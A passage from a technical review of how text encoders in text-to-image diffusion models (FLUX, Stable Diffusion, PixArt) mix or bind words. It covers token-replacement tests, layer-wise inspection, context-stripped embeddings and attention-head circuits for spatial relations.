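|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | the rest of the prompt changed the item's vectors |
| wrong | wrong | the model reads the word this way by default, or can't draw the item |
| right | right | the error comes from another token's vectors or from the image model |

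Padding vectors make better replacements than zeros because they resemble what the encoder normally produces. They have to be clean, because the padding in an encoded prompt can carry information about the prompt. Image models often use this padding, although language models normally ignore it. *Padding Tone* (2025), which introduced the replacement test, examined six image models with 500 prompts and ten seeds each. In Stable Diffusion 2 and 3, SDXL and FLUX.1 schnell, whose text encoders stayed frozen during training, swapping the prompt's padding for clean padding made almost no difference. In LDM and a LLaMA-based model, whose text encoders were trained together with the image model, the padding alone was enough to produce pictures related to the prompt.

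FLUX.1 also writes information into the padding during denoising. When the researchers replaced the word vectors before every attention block at every step, so that only the padding could pass on information about the prompt, the pictures still resembled the normal ones. Their average similarity was 0.72, on a scale where identical pictures score 1 and pictures from clean padding score 0.46. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding preserved the cosy style but not the scene. Padding that is clean when it leaves the encoder can therefore still pick up prompt information inside the image model.

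The CLIP summary vector and the marker at the end of the text can also spoil the test. In FLUX.1, the investigator also has to neutralise the summary vector. In models that rely on CLIP, the end-of-text marker contains much of the prompt's meaning. For SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, Kaplan and colleagues found that pictures from this marker alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt. Once the test replaces the marker, the image model may have little left to use. More than half of the items in SDXL-Turbo had no token that could depict them by itself, compared with 11% in FLUX.1 schnell, whose main encoder is T5. A blank or abstract picture from an isolated CLIP token is therefore weak evidence about what the token contains.

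### How often items mix

Kaplan and colleagues applied the test to 1,053 prompts from two public collections, DrawBench and PartiPrompts, with five seeds per prompt. They treated a fixed expression such as "hot air balloon" as a single item and got 3,891 different items. Most of their results are for FLUX.1 schnell. They used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to judge the pictures.

They first tested each token of an item separately. In 89% of cases at least one token could produce the whole item by itself, and usually only one or two could. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough to produce the bridge. An investigator who patches the wrong token may see no effect and wrongly conclude that the encoder isn't involved, so patching every token of the item is safer.

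The remaining tokens are mostly redundant. When the researchers removed them from 339 prompts, about 99% of the prompts that had worked still worked. Overall accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.0%, but this is a net gain of only 12 prompts, so it is hard to judge how reliable the improvement is. A simple linear classifier could identify redundant tokens from their vectors with 83% accuracy, which saves generating a picture for each one.

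Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether one item's vectors also depict another item. They counted information as flowing from "lake" to "reflection" if a lake appeared in pictures generated from the vectors for "reflection" in the full prompt, but not in pictures generated from "reflection" encoded alone. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 10.65%. Information flowed to later items about as often as to earlier ones, as expected from T5, where every token can draw on every other. In SANA, a model whose encoder lets each token draw only on earlier tokens, the rate was 17.45%.

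Some of this flow is harmless or useful, because adjectives are supposed to affect nouns. After removing pairs that belong together, such as "old" and "man", the researchers estimated unintended flow at 6.5%. More surprisingly, they found little of the useful kind. In "a green dog", they found no sign of green in the vector at "dog". If that is typical, the noun's vector usually contains no colour, so a wrong colour in that vector usually isn't the reason a dog is wrongly coloured.

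That conclusion is tentative, because image models learn from complete prompts and rarely or never see a single vector surrounded by padding in training. The vector at "dog" may contain green in a form that the image model can use only together with the vector at "green". Evidence from other work is mixed. According to Kaplan and colleagues, *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that T5 can merge several items into one token. But *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion transformers often work with vectors stripped of context.

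The grader's errors also make the results less certain. On a sample of 100 cases labeled by humans, Qwen2-VL was right 93% of the time about whether an item was present, but only 81% of the time about flow between items. Its 19% error rate on flow is larger than the measured flow rate of 10.65%. The sample probably contained more difficult cases than the full set, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the flow rate is best treated as a rough estimate.

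### A zebra that becomes a crossing

The most visible errors from mixing in the encoder involve ambiguous words. Kaplan and colleagues analyzed a case in which FLUX.1 is given the prompt "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station" and draws a pedestrian crossing next to the station.

They first generated a picture from only the zebra's vectors, taken from the encoding of the full prompt. It showed a crossing, so the wrong sense was already present in the encoder's output. Next they encoded "standing zebra" alone and got the animal, so the image model can draw zebras and doesn't draw a crossing for the word by default. Finally, they replaced only the "standing zebra" vectors in the full prompt with the ones encoded alone. The picture now showed a zebra beside a bus station.

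The last step is the most convincing because the image model receives a nearly normal prompt that still includes the bus station. It also shows that the zebra's own vectors are enough to change the outcome. The researchers encoded "standing zebra" rather than "zebra" because encoding an item without its modifiers would lose details the user asked for.

To test how general this is, they collected 110 prompts containing an ambiguous word whose meaning was clear to human readers but which the model drew in the wrong sense. Some came from Rassin and colleagues, and GPT-4o helped write the rest. In 93% of the prompts, the item's vectors gave the wrong sense when taken from the full prompt but the right one when the item was encoded with only its own modifiers. Replacing the full-prompt vectors with the separately encoded ones fixed most of the pictures. The table shows the share of prompts with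 leakage, including results for a rival method, RAG-Diffusion, which confines the attention for each item to a box in the picture.

| Model | No change | RAG-Diffusion | Replaced vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |

This is strong evidence that the encoder causes this particular failure. Some leakage may remain because the other tokens also drew on the context, so a vector such as the one at "station" could still contain information about the crossing. The image model might also make the association by itself.

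But the 93% comes from prompts that Kaplan and colleagues chose because they fail through an ambiguous word, so it doesn't apply to compositional failures in general. None of these prompts tests whether the encoder swaps the colours of a cube and a sphere, for example.

The same paper has evidence that missing objects often have a different cause. When no single token of an item could produce a picture of it, the item was usually missing even from pictures made with all of its tokens. The researchers then used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a new prompt and has a language model describe it. T5's decoder gave a correct description in 67% of these cases. For "tuba", which FLUX.1 failed to draw, it described a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece. The encoder had evidently represented the tuba, but the image model couldn't turn the vector into a picture.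 In the other 33%, the encoder may lack the concept, or Patchscopes may have failed to extract it.

Leakage also occurs in models whose vectors researchers can't inspect. For Google's Nano Banana, Kaplan and colleagues could only use control prompts, such as the prompt about bats with "baseball stadium" changed to "football stadium". They counted leakage when the control gave the intended sense and the original didn't. The rate was 26% over the same 110 prompts, and 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading context. The difference is consistent with an encoder in which only earlier words can affect a word's vector, but control prompts can't confirm that explanation.

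Newer open models have a related problem with lettering. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) reports that words meant only as writing in the picture, such as the text on a sign, can change the scene around them. FLUX.2 dev averaged 0.644 on a score for whether the words' meaning appears outside the lettering, which is above the paper's threshold for leakage. This can happen even when the model spells the words correctly. The scores come from finished pictures, so they don't show whether the encoder causes the problem, but an investigator could apply the zebra test by encoding the quoted words alone and patching in the resulting vectors. If the words then no longer affect the rest of the scene, the encoder is probably responsible.

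### Following the prompt through the encoder's layers

The replacement test examines the encoder's output. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, look at how that output develops. They stop the encoder after some layer $l$, take the vectors $\mathbf{h}^l$ for the whole prompt, and pass them through the encoder's final normalisation step, $\mathrm{ln}_f$, which puts them on the scale the image model expects. Then they generate a picture as usual:

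$$I = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(\mathbf{h}^l)\big)$$

The method needs no extra training. Toker and colleagues applied it to every fourth layer of Stable Diffusion 2.1's CLIP encoder and DeepFloyd IF's T5 encoder, with four seeds per prompt.

In T5, single objects such as "a dog" became recognisable between layers 4 and 16. An object with a colour took until layers 16 to 20, and two objects with different colours took until layers 20 to 24, at the end of the encoder. Before that, the pictures often contained the right elements in the wrong arrangement. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the final layer produced a cake on a cloud. Toker and colleagues call the early representations a "bag of concepts".

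The failures are more useful for diagnosis because equally wrong images can arise differently in the encoder. With "a green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers gave a green cat and a blue rocket separately, but the last layer failed to combine them. With "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. The encoder may never have paired "green" with "bear", perhaps because "black bear" is a familiar phrase.

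Toker and colleagues counted both patterns among two-object prompts that failed in at least 75% of final pictures. In 40% of the failures with T5, and 70% with CLIP, at least one object never appeared in its correct colour at any earlier layer. In the rest, each object had the right colour at some earlier layer, but the model later lost it. The two objects may have had their correct colours at different layers, so even in these cases the encoder may never have represented the whole scene correctly.

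A pair such as "green" and "bear" may also never form because the image model can't draw a green bear at all, which the prompt "a green bear" would test. For prompts with a single coloured object or a spatial relation, about 80% of failures had a correct picture at some earlier layer. Some of those pictures may be correct by luck, since testing five or six more layers also means generating five or six more pictures. Generating the same number of extra pictures from the final layer would show how much luck contributes.

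The image model also learned to use only the final layer's vectors, so a poor picture from layer 8 may mean either that the information isn't there yet or that the image model can't use it in that form. Anyone adapting the method to FLUX.2 would have to decide which of its three encoder layers to replace.

### Why the first object dominates in CLIP

Diffusion Lens also found that in T5, the noun higher in the sentence's grammatical structure tended to appear at an earlier layer, wherever it stood in the prompt. In CLIP, the noun mentioned first tended to appear earlier, whatever its grammatical role.

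CLIP's causal design offers an explanation. A mask $M$ in its attention hides later tokens:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}+M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

Softmax turns the minus-infinity scores of later tokens into weights of zero. In "a cat and a dog", every vector from "cat" onwards can therefore contain information about the cat, but only those from "dog" onwards can contain information about the dog, which gives the first animal an advantage.

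Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, measured the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 400 prompts, each naming two of 17 animals. The first animal appeared alone in 46% of pictures and the second alone in 20%, a ratio of 2.3. When the researchers reversed the order and kept the seeds, the advantage moved to the other animal. They then hid some of the text vectors from the image model, or replaced the second animal's vector with one from "a photo of a dog". An automatic grader, which agreed with people 81% of the time, sorted the pictures:

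| Picture shows | Unchanged | All words hidden | First animal hidden | Second animal hidden | Second animal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both animals | 12.25% | 3% | 2.75% | 0.5% | 7% |
| a blend of the two | 20.25% | 17.75% | 9% | 4.25% | 17.25% |
| only the first | 46% | 33.25% | 3% | 89% | 44% |
| only the second | 20% | 42% | 82% | 1.75% | 30.25% |
| neither | 1.5% | 4% | 3.25% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

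With every word hidden, the model still drew at least one of the animals in 96% of pictures. It could only have got them from the remaining special tokens, which were the start marker, the end marker and the padding. Tunanyan, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw something similar in *Multi-Concept T2I-Zero*, in the attention maps of one picture, where a pot received little attention through the word "pot" and came mostly from the tokens after the prompt. *Padding Tone* found that frozen CLIP encoders put almost nothing useful in the padding, so the end marker may have carried most of the information about the animals. Chen and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because it kept both the end marker and the padding.

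The table also shows roughly how much of the first animal ends up in the second one's vector. When the first animal was hidden, it still appeared in some form in about 15% of pictures (the sum of the first three rows). When the second was hidden, it did so in 6.5%, and those appearances must have come from the special tokens, because the first animal's vector can't contain the second. The gap is in the direction expected from CLIP's mask, but it is small. In most pictures, the vector at "dog" produced only a dog.

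Tunanyan and colleagues also tested word order, using the prompt "a photo of a cat and a dog". Swapping the two words' vectors before they entered the text encoder changed which animal dominated the image, but swapping the encoder's output vectors did not. The advantage therefore comes from the vector the encoder produces, not the position at which the image model receives it. The dominant animal's vector also often had a larger norm (length). All of this evidence comes from a handful of example pictures, so the experiment is more useful as a test to repeat than as a measurement.

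If mixing in the encoder were the main reason for missing animals, a clean vector for the second animal should bring it back. The last column of the table shows that the ratio between the two animals fell from 2.3 to 1.45, but pictures with both also became rarer, dropping from 12.25% to 7%. Chen and colleagues then developed a gentler correction, which makes the second animal's vector more like its clean version without replacing it. In a separate set of runs, this correction reduced the ratio from 2.65 to 1.39, but pictures with both animals only rose from 14.5% to 15%. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder therefore seems to have much more influence on which animal appears than on whether both do.

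### Warning signs in CLIP's vectors

Generating pictures for every item and layer is slow, and a measure computed from the text vectors alone would be quicker. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, propose two for models with CLIP encoders. The first, token entropy, measures how evenly a vector spreads its size over its $d$ coordinates. For a vector $c_i$ with coordinates $c_{i,j}$,

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{|c_{i,j}|}{\sum_k |c_{i,k}|}, \qquad \mathcal{H}_i = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_j p_{i,j}\log p_{i,j}$$

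A vector with four equal coordinates has an entropy of 1, and one with a single nonzero coordinate has an entropy of 0. For (3, 1, 0, 0), the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is about 0.41.

Objects and attributes later in the prompt had higher entropy, and concepts with higher entropy were more likely to be missing or wrong in the picture. Some nouns occur more often near the end of prompts, so Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with nouns that appeared in both earlier and later positions. These nouns still had higher entropy in the later position. The average difference was only 0.0033, but it was consistent across nouns.

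High entropy in CLIP largely means that a vector points in the average direction shared by all the encoder's vectors, which makes it less distinctive. Hong and colleagues tested whether this matters by rotating concept vectors without changing their length. Rotating them towards the shared direction raised the rate of lost concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3%. Random rotations of the same size had almost no effect. The direction therefore has a causal but modest effect, since about four-fifths of the losses remained after vectors were rotated away from it. High entropy is a reason to test a concept further, but it isn't enough to predict whether the concept will go missing.

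The second measure is the attention between an adjective and a noun in CLIP's first layer. Hong and colleagues stopped other tokens from attending to an attribute, such as a colour, in that layer only. The attribute's loss rate rose by 58.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point when they did the same in a middle layer. As a control, they hid function words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer. This moved the text vectors 8.4 times as far but raised the loss rate by only 1.5 points, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result. In CLIP, an attribute apparently has to reach other tokens very early to have its full effect on the picture.

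First-layer attention is too weak a signal to diagnose whether the encoder has paired the right words in a single prompt. Hong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.98 for the smaller CLIP encoder, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that correct pairs always score higher than incorrect ones. But adjectives usually stand next to their nouns, and nearby tokens attend to each other more anyway. When the researchers compared correct and incorrect pairs at equal distances, the AUC dropped to 0.63, so most of the apparent signal came from distance.

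Hong and colleagues use both measures to adjust the text vectors before generation. On the colour prompts of T2I-CompBench, this raised SDXL's score from 0.594 to 0.700. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has a T5 encoder as well as CLIP, the score rose only from 0.777 to 0.783. Stable Diffusion 3.5 started from a higher score, and it may depend less on CLIP's vectors.

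## Finding out whether the encoder or the image model combines the words

Replacing the vectors for one item shows whether that item's vectors contain information from the rest of the prompt, but not where a model normally links "red" to "cube" or determines that the cube goes on the left.

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Spingarn and colleagues removed the context from the text vectors of large image models, and the pictures often matched the prompt as well as before. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan trained small image models from scratch. One of these models took the spatial relation between two objects from the vector of a word other than the one naming the relation, and only the encoder could have put that information there.

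### Stripping the context from every word

Spingarn and colleagues average out what a word's vector picks up from the rest of the sentence. For a word $w$ at position $p$ in the prompt, they collect a set $S_{w,p}$ of unrelated sentences with the same word in the same position, encode each one, and take the mean:

$$\bar e(w,p) = \frac{1}{|S_{w,p}|}\sum_{s \in S_{w,p}} E(s)_p$$

Here $E(s)_p$ is the encoder's vector at position $p$ of sentence $s$. Averaging keeps the word's meaning and position, which the vectors share, and largely cancels out the influence of the other words. Most sentences come from two image-caption collections. A language model generated extra sentences for rare tokens and for words that the tokenizer splits.

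They built three versions of these stripped embeddings, each keeping a little more than the one before:

- A bag of tokens averages each token over sentences that contain it anywhere. This loses words that the tokenizer splits. "Housework" and "workhouse" both consist of the tokens "house" and "work", so the image model can't tell them apart.
- A bag of words averages the tokens of a split word only over sentences that contain the whole word. "Housework" is now distinct, but "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" still give the same set of vectors.
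- A bag of position-tagged words also requires the word to be in the same position, as in the formula above. This works because encoders leave a trace of position in each vector. When Spingarn and colleagues guessed the positions of 230,000 tokens from their vectors alone, most guesses were exactly right.

None of these vectors contains information about which colour goes with which object. With position tags, though, the image model could match them by word order, since an adjective usually comes just before its noun.

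The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 schnell and the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 klein without retraining them. A vision-language model, Gemma-3, compared each picture with one made from the full embeddings and judged which matched the prompt significantly better, if either did. The table shows how often the stripped version was no worse. The short prompts come from GenEval and the long ones from DPG-Bench, a benchmark of detailed descriptions.

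| Stripped embedding | SD 3, short | FLUX.1, short | FLUX.2, short | SD 3, long | FLUX.1, long | FLUX.2, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 44% | 53% | 33% | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| Words | 69% | 59% | 44% | 17% | 19% | 14% |
| Words with positions | 69% | 74% | 67% | 47% | 57% | 42% |

With position tags, the rate was about 65% or higher in six of the nine combinations of model and short-prompt collection, and it never fell below 54%. Position matters most in long prompts, where the same words can be paired in many more ways. The stripped embeddings did worst on prompts that ask for lettering, with rates between 24% and 37%. Encoders give a word in quotation marks a different vector from the same word without them, and averaging removes that difference.

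The "no worse" result is weaker than it sounds because Gemma-3 was told to report no difference when both pictures were poor. A prompt that the image model fails with both embeddings therefore counts in favour of the stripped one. Win rates are a fairer comparison. On GenEval prompts, full embeddings won 31% of comparisons and stripped ones 27% for Stable Diffusion 3. The figures were 26% and 18% for FLUX.1 schnell, and 33% and 3% for FLUX.2 klein, so stripping clearly hurt FLUX.2 klein's results.

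People noticed fewer differences than Gemma-3 detected. In a small study with 25 participants and 30 prompts each from DrawBench and GenEval, neither picture had a significant advantage on 63% of the DrawBench prompts and 60% of the GenEval prompts. Where participants had a preference, they more often preferred the picture made with the full embeddings.

GenEval's own scores separate the kinds of combination. Each cell gives the score with full embeddings, then with position-tagged words:

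| Model | Two objects | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 → 77.5 | 27.8 → 23.8 | 52.0 → 49.8 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 90.4 → 88.8 | 31.6 → 36.3 | 54.8 → 55.1 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 92.7 → 58.9 | 62.4 → 55.8 | 66.8 → 49.5 |

In the FLUX.1 row, removing the context hardly changed the score from 54.8. If mixing in the encoder caused most of this model's binding errors, removing the context should have fixed many of them and raised the score well above that. Either most of these errors arise in the image model, or removing the context fixed some prompts and broke about as many others. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would distinguish between the two.

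Spingarn and colleagues describe the stripped embeddings as on par with the full ones in these scores. That is true for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 schnell but not for FLUX.2 klein, which lost 34 points on prompts with two objects and 17 on attribute binding. The reason is unclear. FLUX.2 klein lost only 7 points on prompts about position, which also name two objects, so it can evidently draw two objects without context. It is the only one of the three with a general language model as its encoder, and it may have learned to depend on that encoder more. It may also handle averaged vectors less well.

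### U-Nets depend more on the encoder

Older image models failed this test. On DrawBench prompts with position-tagged words, the stripped version was at least as good in only 0.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL. The pictures were unrelated to the prompts and looked rather alike. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets rely heavily on the encoder to interpret language, while diffusion transformers can interpret it themselves.

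Joint attention may explain this, because it lets Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models combine "red" and "cube" after the encoder has processed them. A U-Net keeps its text vectors fixed, so it can only combine the words indirectly, through the image patches that attend to them.

But these two U-Nets also differ from the transformers in their encoder. Both use only CLIP, which Kaplan and colleagues found relies heavily on the end marker. A stripped embedding can't have a meaningful end marker, because the marker follows every prompt and averaging it across prompts gives a result that describes none of them. CLIP could therefore be causing the collapse, rather than the U-Nets.

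To separate the two explanations, Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer, each with about 30 million parameters, on the same T5 vectors. They used 10,000 tiny pictures of coloured shapes with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". When they switched to stripped embeddings, the transformer's pictures were no worse in 67.56% of comparisons, while the U-Net's were no worse in 26.27%.

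CLIP can't explain the large gap. The transformer's own result is less impressive, because the captions use only two relations, "left of" and "right of". A model that had lost the relation entirely but still drew the right shapes in the right colours would place them correctly half the time by chance. The transformer could therefore have lost much of its information about position and still scored 67.56%. The U-Net's 26.27% is well below half, so the U-Net must have lost more than the relation.

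Both small models were also trained on full embeddings and received embeddings stripped of context only in the test. The U-Net's failure shows that it had learned to depend on context, but it might have worked without context if it had been trained that way. Wang and colleagues tried training models without context, but only transformers.

### A circuit that places two objects

Wang and colleagues used 10,000 pictures of two shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions, such as "red triangle is above blue circle", follow a fixed pattern and describe eight spatial relations in several wordings. The image models are small versions of PixArt, a diffusion transformer that receives text through cross-attention. The largest has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

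The researchers varied the text encoder. One image model received vectors from T5, and another received a fixed vector of random numbers for each token, about as long as a T5 vector, plus a signal for the token's position. The random vectors contain no information about meaning or context, so the image model has to learn from the pictures what each one stands for.

The model with random vectors got the relation right in 84% of pictures, and the one with T5 in 81%. Without the position signal, accuracy on relations fell to 21%, although shapes and colours remained mostly correct. This agrees with Spingarn and colleagues' claim that a diffusion transformer can learn to combine words by itself if it has the words and their order.

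To find out how, Wang and colleagues had to search more than ten million attention maps. Averaging them all would have blurred together heads that do different things, so they developed a summary called the attention synopsis:

1. Generate 49 pictures for a prompt and record every cross-attention map.
2. Find the shapes in each finished picture and mark the image patches that each one covers.
3. Mark the text tokens of interest, for example the relation words.
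4. For each head, add up the attention from the marked patches to the marked tokens.
5. Average over the denoising steps, which leaves one number per head.

In symbols, let $A_{\ell,t,h}(i,j)$ be the attention from patch $i$ to token $j$ in layer $\ell$, step $t$ and head $h$. With $m_i$ as the share of patch $i$ that the shape covers, and $n_j$ equal to 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest, the score at one step is

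$$\mathrm{score}_{\ell,t,h} = \sum_{i,j} A_{\ell,t,h}(i,j)\, m_i\, n_j$$

The result is a 12-by-12 grid of numbers for each pairing of a shape with a kind of word. In the model with random vectors, one head, L2H8 (layer 2, head 8), stood out when the researchers paired the first object's patches with the relation words. Another head, L4H3, linked each object's patches to the word for its shape.

The two heads work in sequence. L2H8 is active from the first step, when the picture is still pure noise. Its queries depend mainly on where a patch is, and its keys depend on the relation word. For "above", the match between them is strongest at the top of the picture and weakens steadily towards the bottom. The head uses this gradient to write a kind of tag onto the patches where the first object should go. L4H3 becomes active a few steps later. In this head, the tagged patches attend to the first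 object's shape word, such as "square", and a square forms there.

Wang and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing L2H8's attention to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while removing other heads had negligible effects. An accuracy of 33% is close to chance because the scoring rule is lenient. For example, "above" counts as correct whenever the first object is more than 8 pixels higher, however far it is to the side. Two shapes in random positions would pass about 30% of the time, averaged over the eight relations. Removing L4H3's attention to the shape words had a smaller effect, cutting shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, so the model must have other ways to determine which shape to draw.

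They also tested the link between the heads by adding L2H8's output to the position signals of the image patches and feeding the result to L4H3. Patches with the tag then attended to "square". Without the tag, there was no clear pattern. This test shows what one head passes to the other, which ablation alone can't show. The same kind of relation head appeared in two smaller models, but not in the smallest, which got relations right less than 10% of the time.

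### Reading the relation from another word

With T5 vectors, Wang and colleagues found no clear relation head in the attention synopsis. They then hid one text token at a time from the image model. Hiding the relation words made little difference, so the model could place a triangle above a circle without access to the word "above". Hiding the second shape word cut accuracy on shapes, binding and relations by 50%, and hiding the first cut accuracy on relations by 15%. When they hid the end marker, the picture became completely incoherent.

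In T5, the vector at "circle" can contain information from the whole sentence. Hiding "circle" removes the circle as well as the relation, which could disrupt everything else, so the researchers needed a way to find the relation inside the vector and change only that.

They used variance partitioning, which treats each vector $v$ at the second shape word as a sum of separate contributions:

$$v = \bar v + v_{\text{shape 2}} + v_{\text{colour 2}} + v_{\text{shape 1}} + v_{\text{relation}} + \varepsilon$$

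Here $\bar v$ is the average over all prompts and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the sum can't explain. The contribution of "left of" is roughly the average vector in prompts with that relation, minus $\bar v$. A regression estimates all the contributions together, so that each accounts for the others. The variance that only one factor can explain indicates how prominent that factor is. Before the vectors reach the attention layers, they pass through a small trained network called an adapter, so the researchers measured them on both sides of it:

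| Factor | Variance only it explains, from T5 | After the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Second shape | 37.5% | 14.9% |
| Relation | 12.1% | 21.3% |
| First shape | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Second colour | 4.7% | 8.0% |

When the vector at "circle" leaves T5, it mostly encodes the circle itself. After the adapter, the relation is the most prominent factor. The adapter evidently learned to amplify the part of the vector that the image model needs to place objects.

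The contributions are themselves vectors, so the researchers could add and subtract them. Starting from a prompt with a blue circle to the lower left of a red square, they changed only the vector at "square":

$$v' = v - v_{\text{lower left}} + 3\,v_{\text{upper right}}$$

The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours, even though the prompt still contained the words "lower left". This is good evidence that the image model uses the relation stored at "square". The factor of three means the new relation had to be stronger than in a real prompt, perhaps because other tokens still contained the old one.

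### Finding relation heads from the weights

Once there is a vector for each relation, it is possible to search for relation heads without generating any pictures. For each head, Wang and colleagues multiply the position signal $p_s$ of every patch $s$ by the head's query matrix, and the relation's vector by its key matrix. The dot product gives the score that the relation would receive at that patch:

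$$\phi(s) = (W_Q\, p_s)\cdot(W_K\, v_{\text{relation}})$$

They then compare the map of these scores with an ideal ramp, which for "left of" is highest at the left edge and falls evenly towards the right. Suppose the picture has three columns and the ramp is 1, 0, −1. A head with scores of 5, 3 and 1 differs from its mean by 2, 0 and −2, which matches the ramp perfectly. A head with scores of 1, 5 and 1 is highest in the middle and doesn't match at all. Heads that match well for all eight relations are candidates.

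In the model with T5, this search found one or two heads, most clearly L3H7. L3H7 produces a gradient much like that of L2H8 in the other model, but from the relation stored at the second shape word. A model with a CLIP encoder also took the relation mainly from that word. The search found two heads in that model, L0H2 and L0H5. Removing both left the objects in more or less random positions and made their shapes and colours somewhat less accurate.

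The method assumes that a patch's position mostly determines its query, which is less certain in later layers, where patches have collected other information. It also shows only what a head is suited for, so ablation is still needed to test whether the model uses the head.

### How one extra word moves the objects

The T5 model is sensitive to small changes in wording. Its training captions never put "the" before an object, and adding the word before the second object, as in "red square is above the blue circle", cut relation accuracy from 0.81 to 0.50. Dropping "is" cut it to 0.61. With either change, the accuracy of the model with random vectors stayed between 0.82 and 0.86.

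The extra "the" moved the first object an average of about 34 pixels to the left relative to the second, in a picture 128 pixels wide. The word shifts T5's vector at "circle", and the shift happens to overlap with the directions that the image model associates with being on the left, so the gradient in L3H7 no longer matches the requested relation. Shapes, colours and their pairing were as accurate as before or slightly more accurate. From the pictures alone, someone might conclude that the model can't handle "above", when the cause is an extra word that doesn't change the prompt's meaning.

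Wang and colleagues attribute this fragility to reading several facts from one word's vector, but their results with CLIP cast doubt on that explanation. The CLIP model also reads the relation from the second shape word, yet its accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.78 with the extra "the". The fragility may have more to do with how T5 responds to small words, combined with training captions that all have the same form. A large model trained on many captions containing "the" would likely learn to ignore it.

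### Whether the two studies disagree

Kaplan and colleagues cite the small-model study as evidence that T5 merges words, and Spingarn and colleagues cite it as evidence that the image model combines them. Both are partly right, because one model in the study combines words itself and another uses what T5 has already combined.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments test different things. Stripping the context tests whether a model can do without it, while hiding tokens and adding vectors tests what a model does when the context is there. The results can differ even for the same model. FLUX.1 schnell scored as well on attribute binding without context as with it, so it doesn't need the context for binding. But in the replacement tests on ambiguous words, most of its wrong senses came from the encoder's context.

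Model size and training data also matter. The small T5 model trained on only two shapes at a time and captions with one structure, so a single word's vector reliably contained the relation. In varied captions, the relation may be spread over several words or missing from all of them except the relation word. An image model trained on such captions would do better if it also used the relation word and the word order.

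Wang and colleagues looked for the same mechanisms in PixArt-Sigma, a full-sized pretrained model. Only 8 of 30 object pairs gave better than trivial accuracy after they accounted for the model's tendency to put certain objects on a particular side. When they hid tokens one at a time in the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word mattered most, but the nouns mattered too. The researchers consider this consistent with their small models. It resembles a mixture of the two, because the relation word hardly mattered in the small T5 model. The search through the weights found three candidate heads, but with one prompt and so few successes, this only hints that large models contain similar circuits.

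The evidence suggests that in current models, at least Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the image model pairs most attributes with their objects. For FLUX.2 klein, the evidence is more evenly balanced between the encoder and the image model. Relations are harder to judge because Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 schnell handle them poorly with any embedding.

### Information that is present but hard to use

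A third possibility is that the encoder's vectors contain the right combination, but in a form the image model can't easily use. Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026) argue this in *ORCA*. Newer models have T5 as well as CLIP, and T5 preserves the structure of a sentence much better, yet binding errors persist. They conclude that the information is present but misaligned. T5 learned from text alone, and the usual training objective for image models doesn't directly reward matching T5's representation of a sentence to the layout of a picture.

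Their remedy is an extra training signal. While the image model learns to remove noise, a second loss pushes its internal vectors towards those of DINOv2, a vision model that learned from pictures without captions. The prompt determines which part of the internal vectors the loss applies to. To represent the prompt, the method uses a learned difference between its T5 and CLIP vectors, which is meant to isolate what T5 adds:

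$$\Delta = W z_{\text{T5}} - z_{\text{CLIP}}$$

A small network turns $\Delta$ into a set of 64 perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $K(\Delta)$. With $h$ as the image model's internal vector and $z$ as a 64-number summary of DINOv2's vector for the clean picture, the extra loss is

$$\lVert z - K(\Delta)^{T} h \rVert^2$$

Everything added for this purpose is discarded after training. In a model with 458 million parameters, the GenEval score for attribute binding rose from 0.023 to 0.068 after 150,000 training steps, and the score for position rose from 0.025 to 0.073.

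These are large relative gains, but the model still failed more than nine times in ten. The biggest absolute gain, from 0.431 to 0.638, was for the colour of a single object, where the model doesn't have to choose between objects. The method may therefore make image models learn faster in general. Hemmat and colleagues showed that replacing $\Delta$ with the T5 vector, the CLIP vector or a random one worsens overall picture quality, but they didn't measure how it affects binding. They trained each configuration once and haven't tried the method on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. The misalignment argument is plausible, but their experiments don't distinguish it well from a general training benefit.

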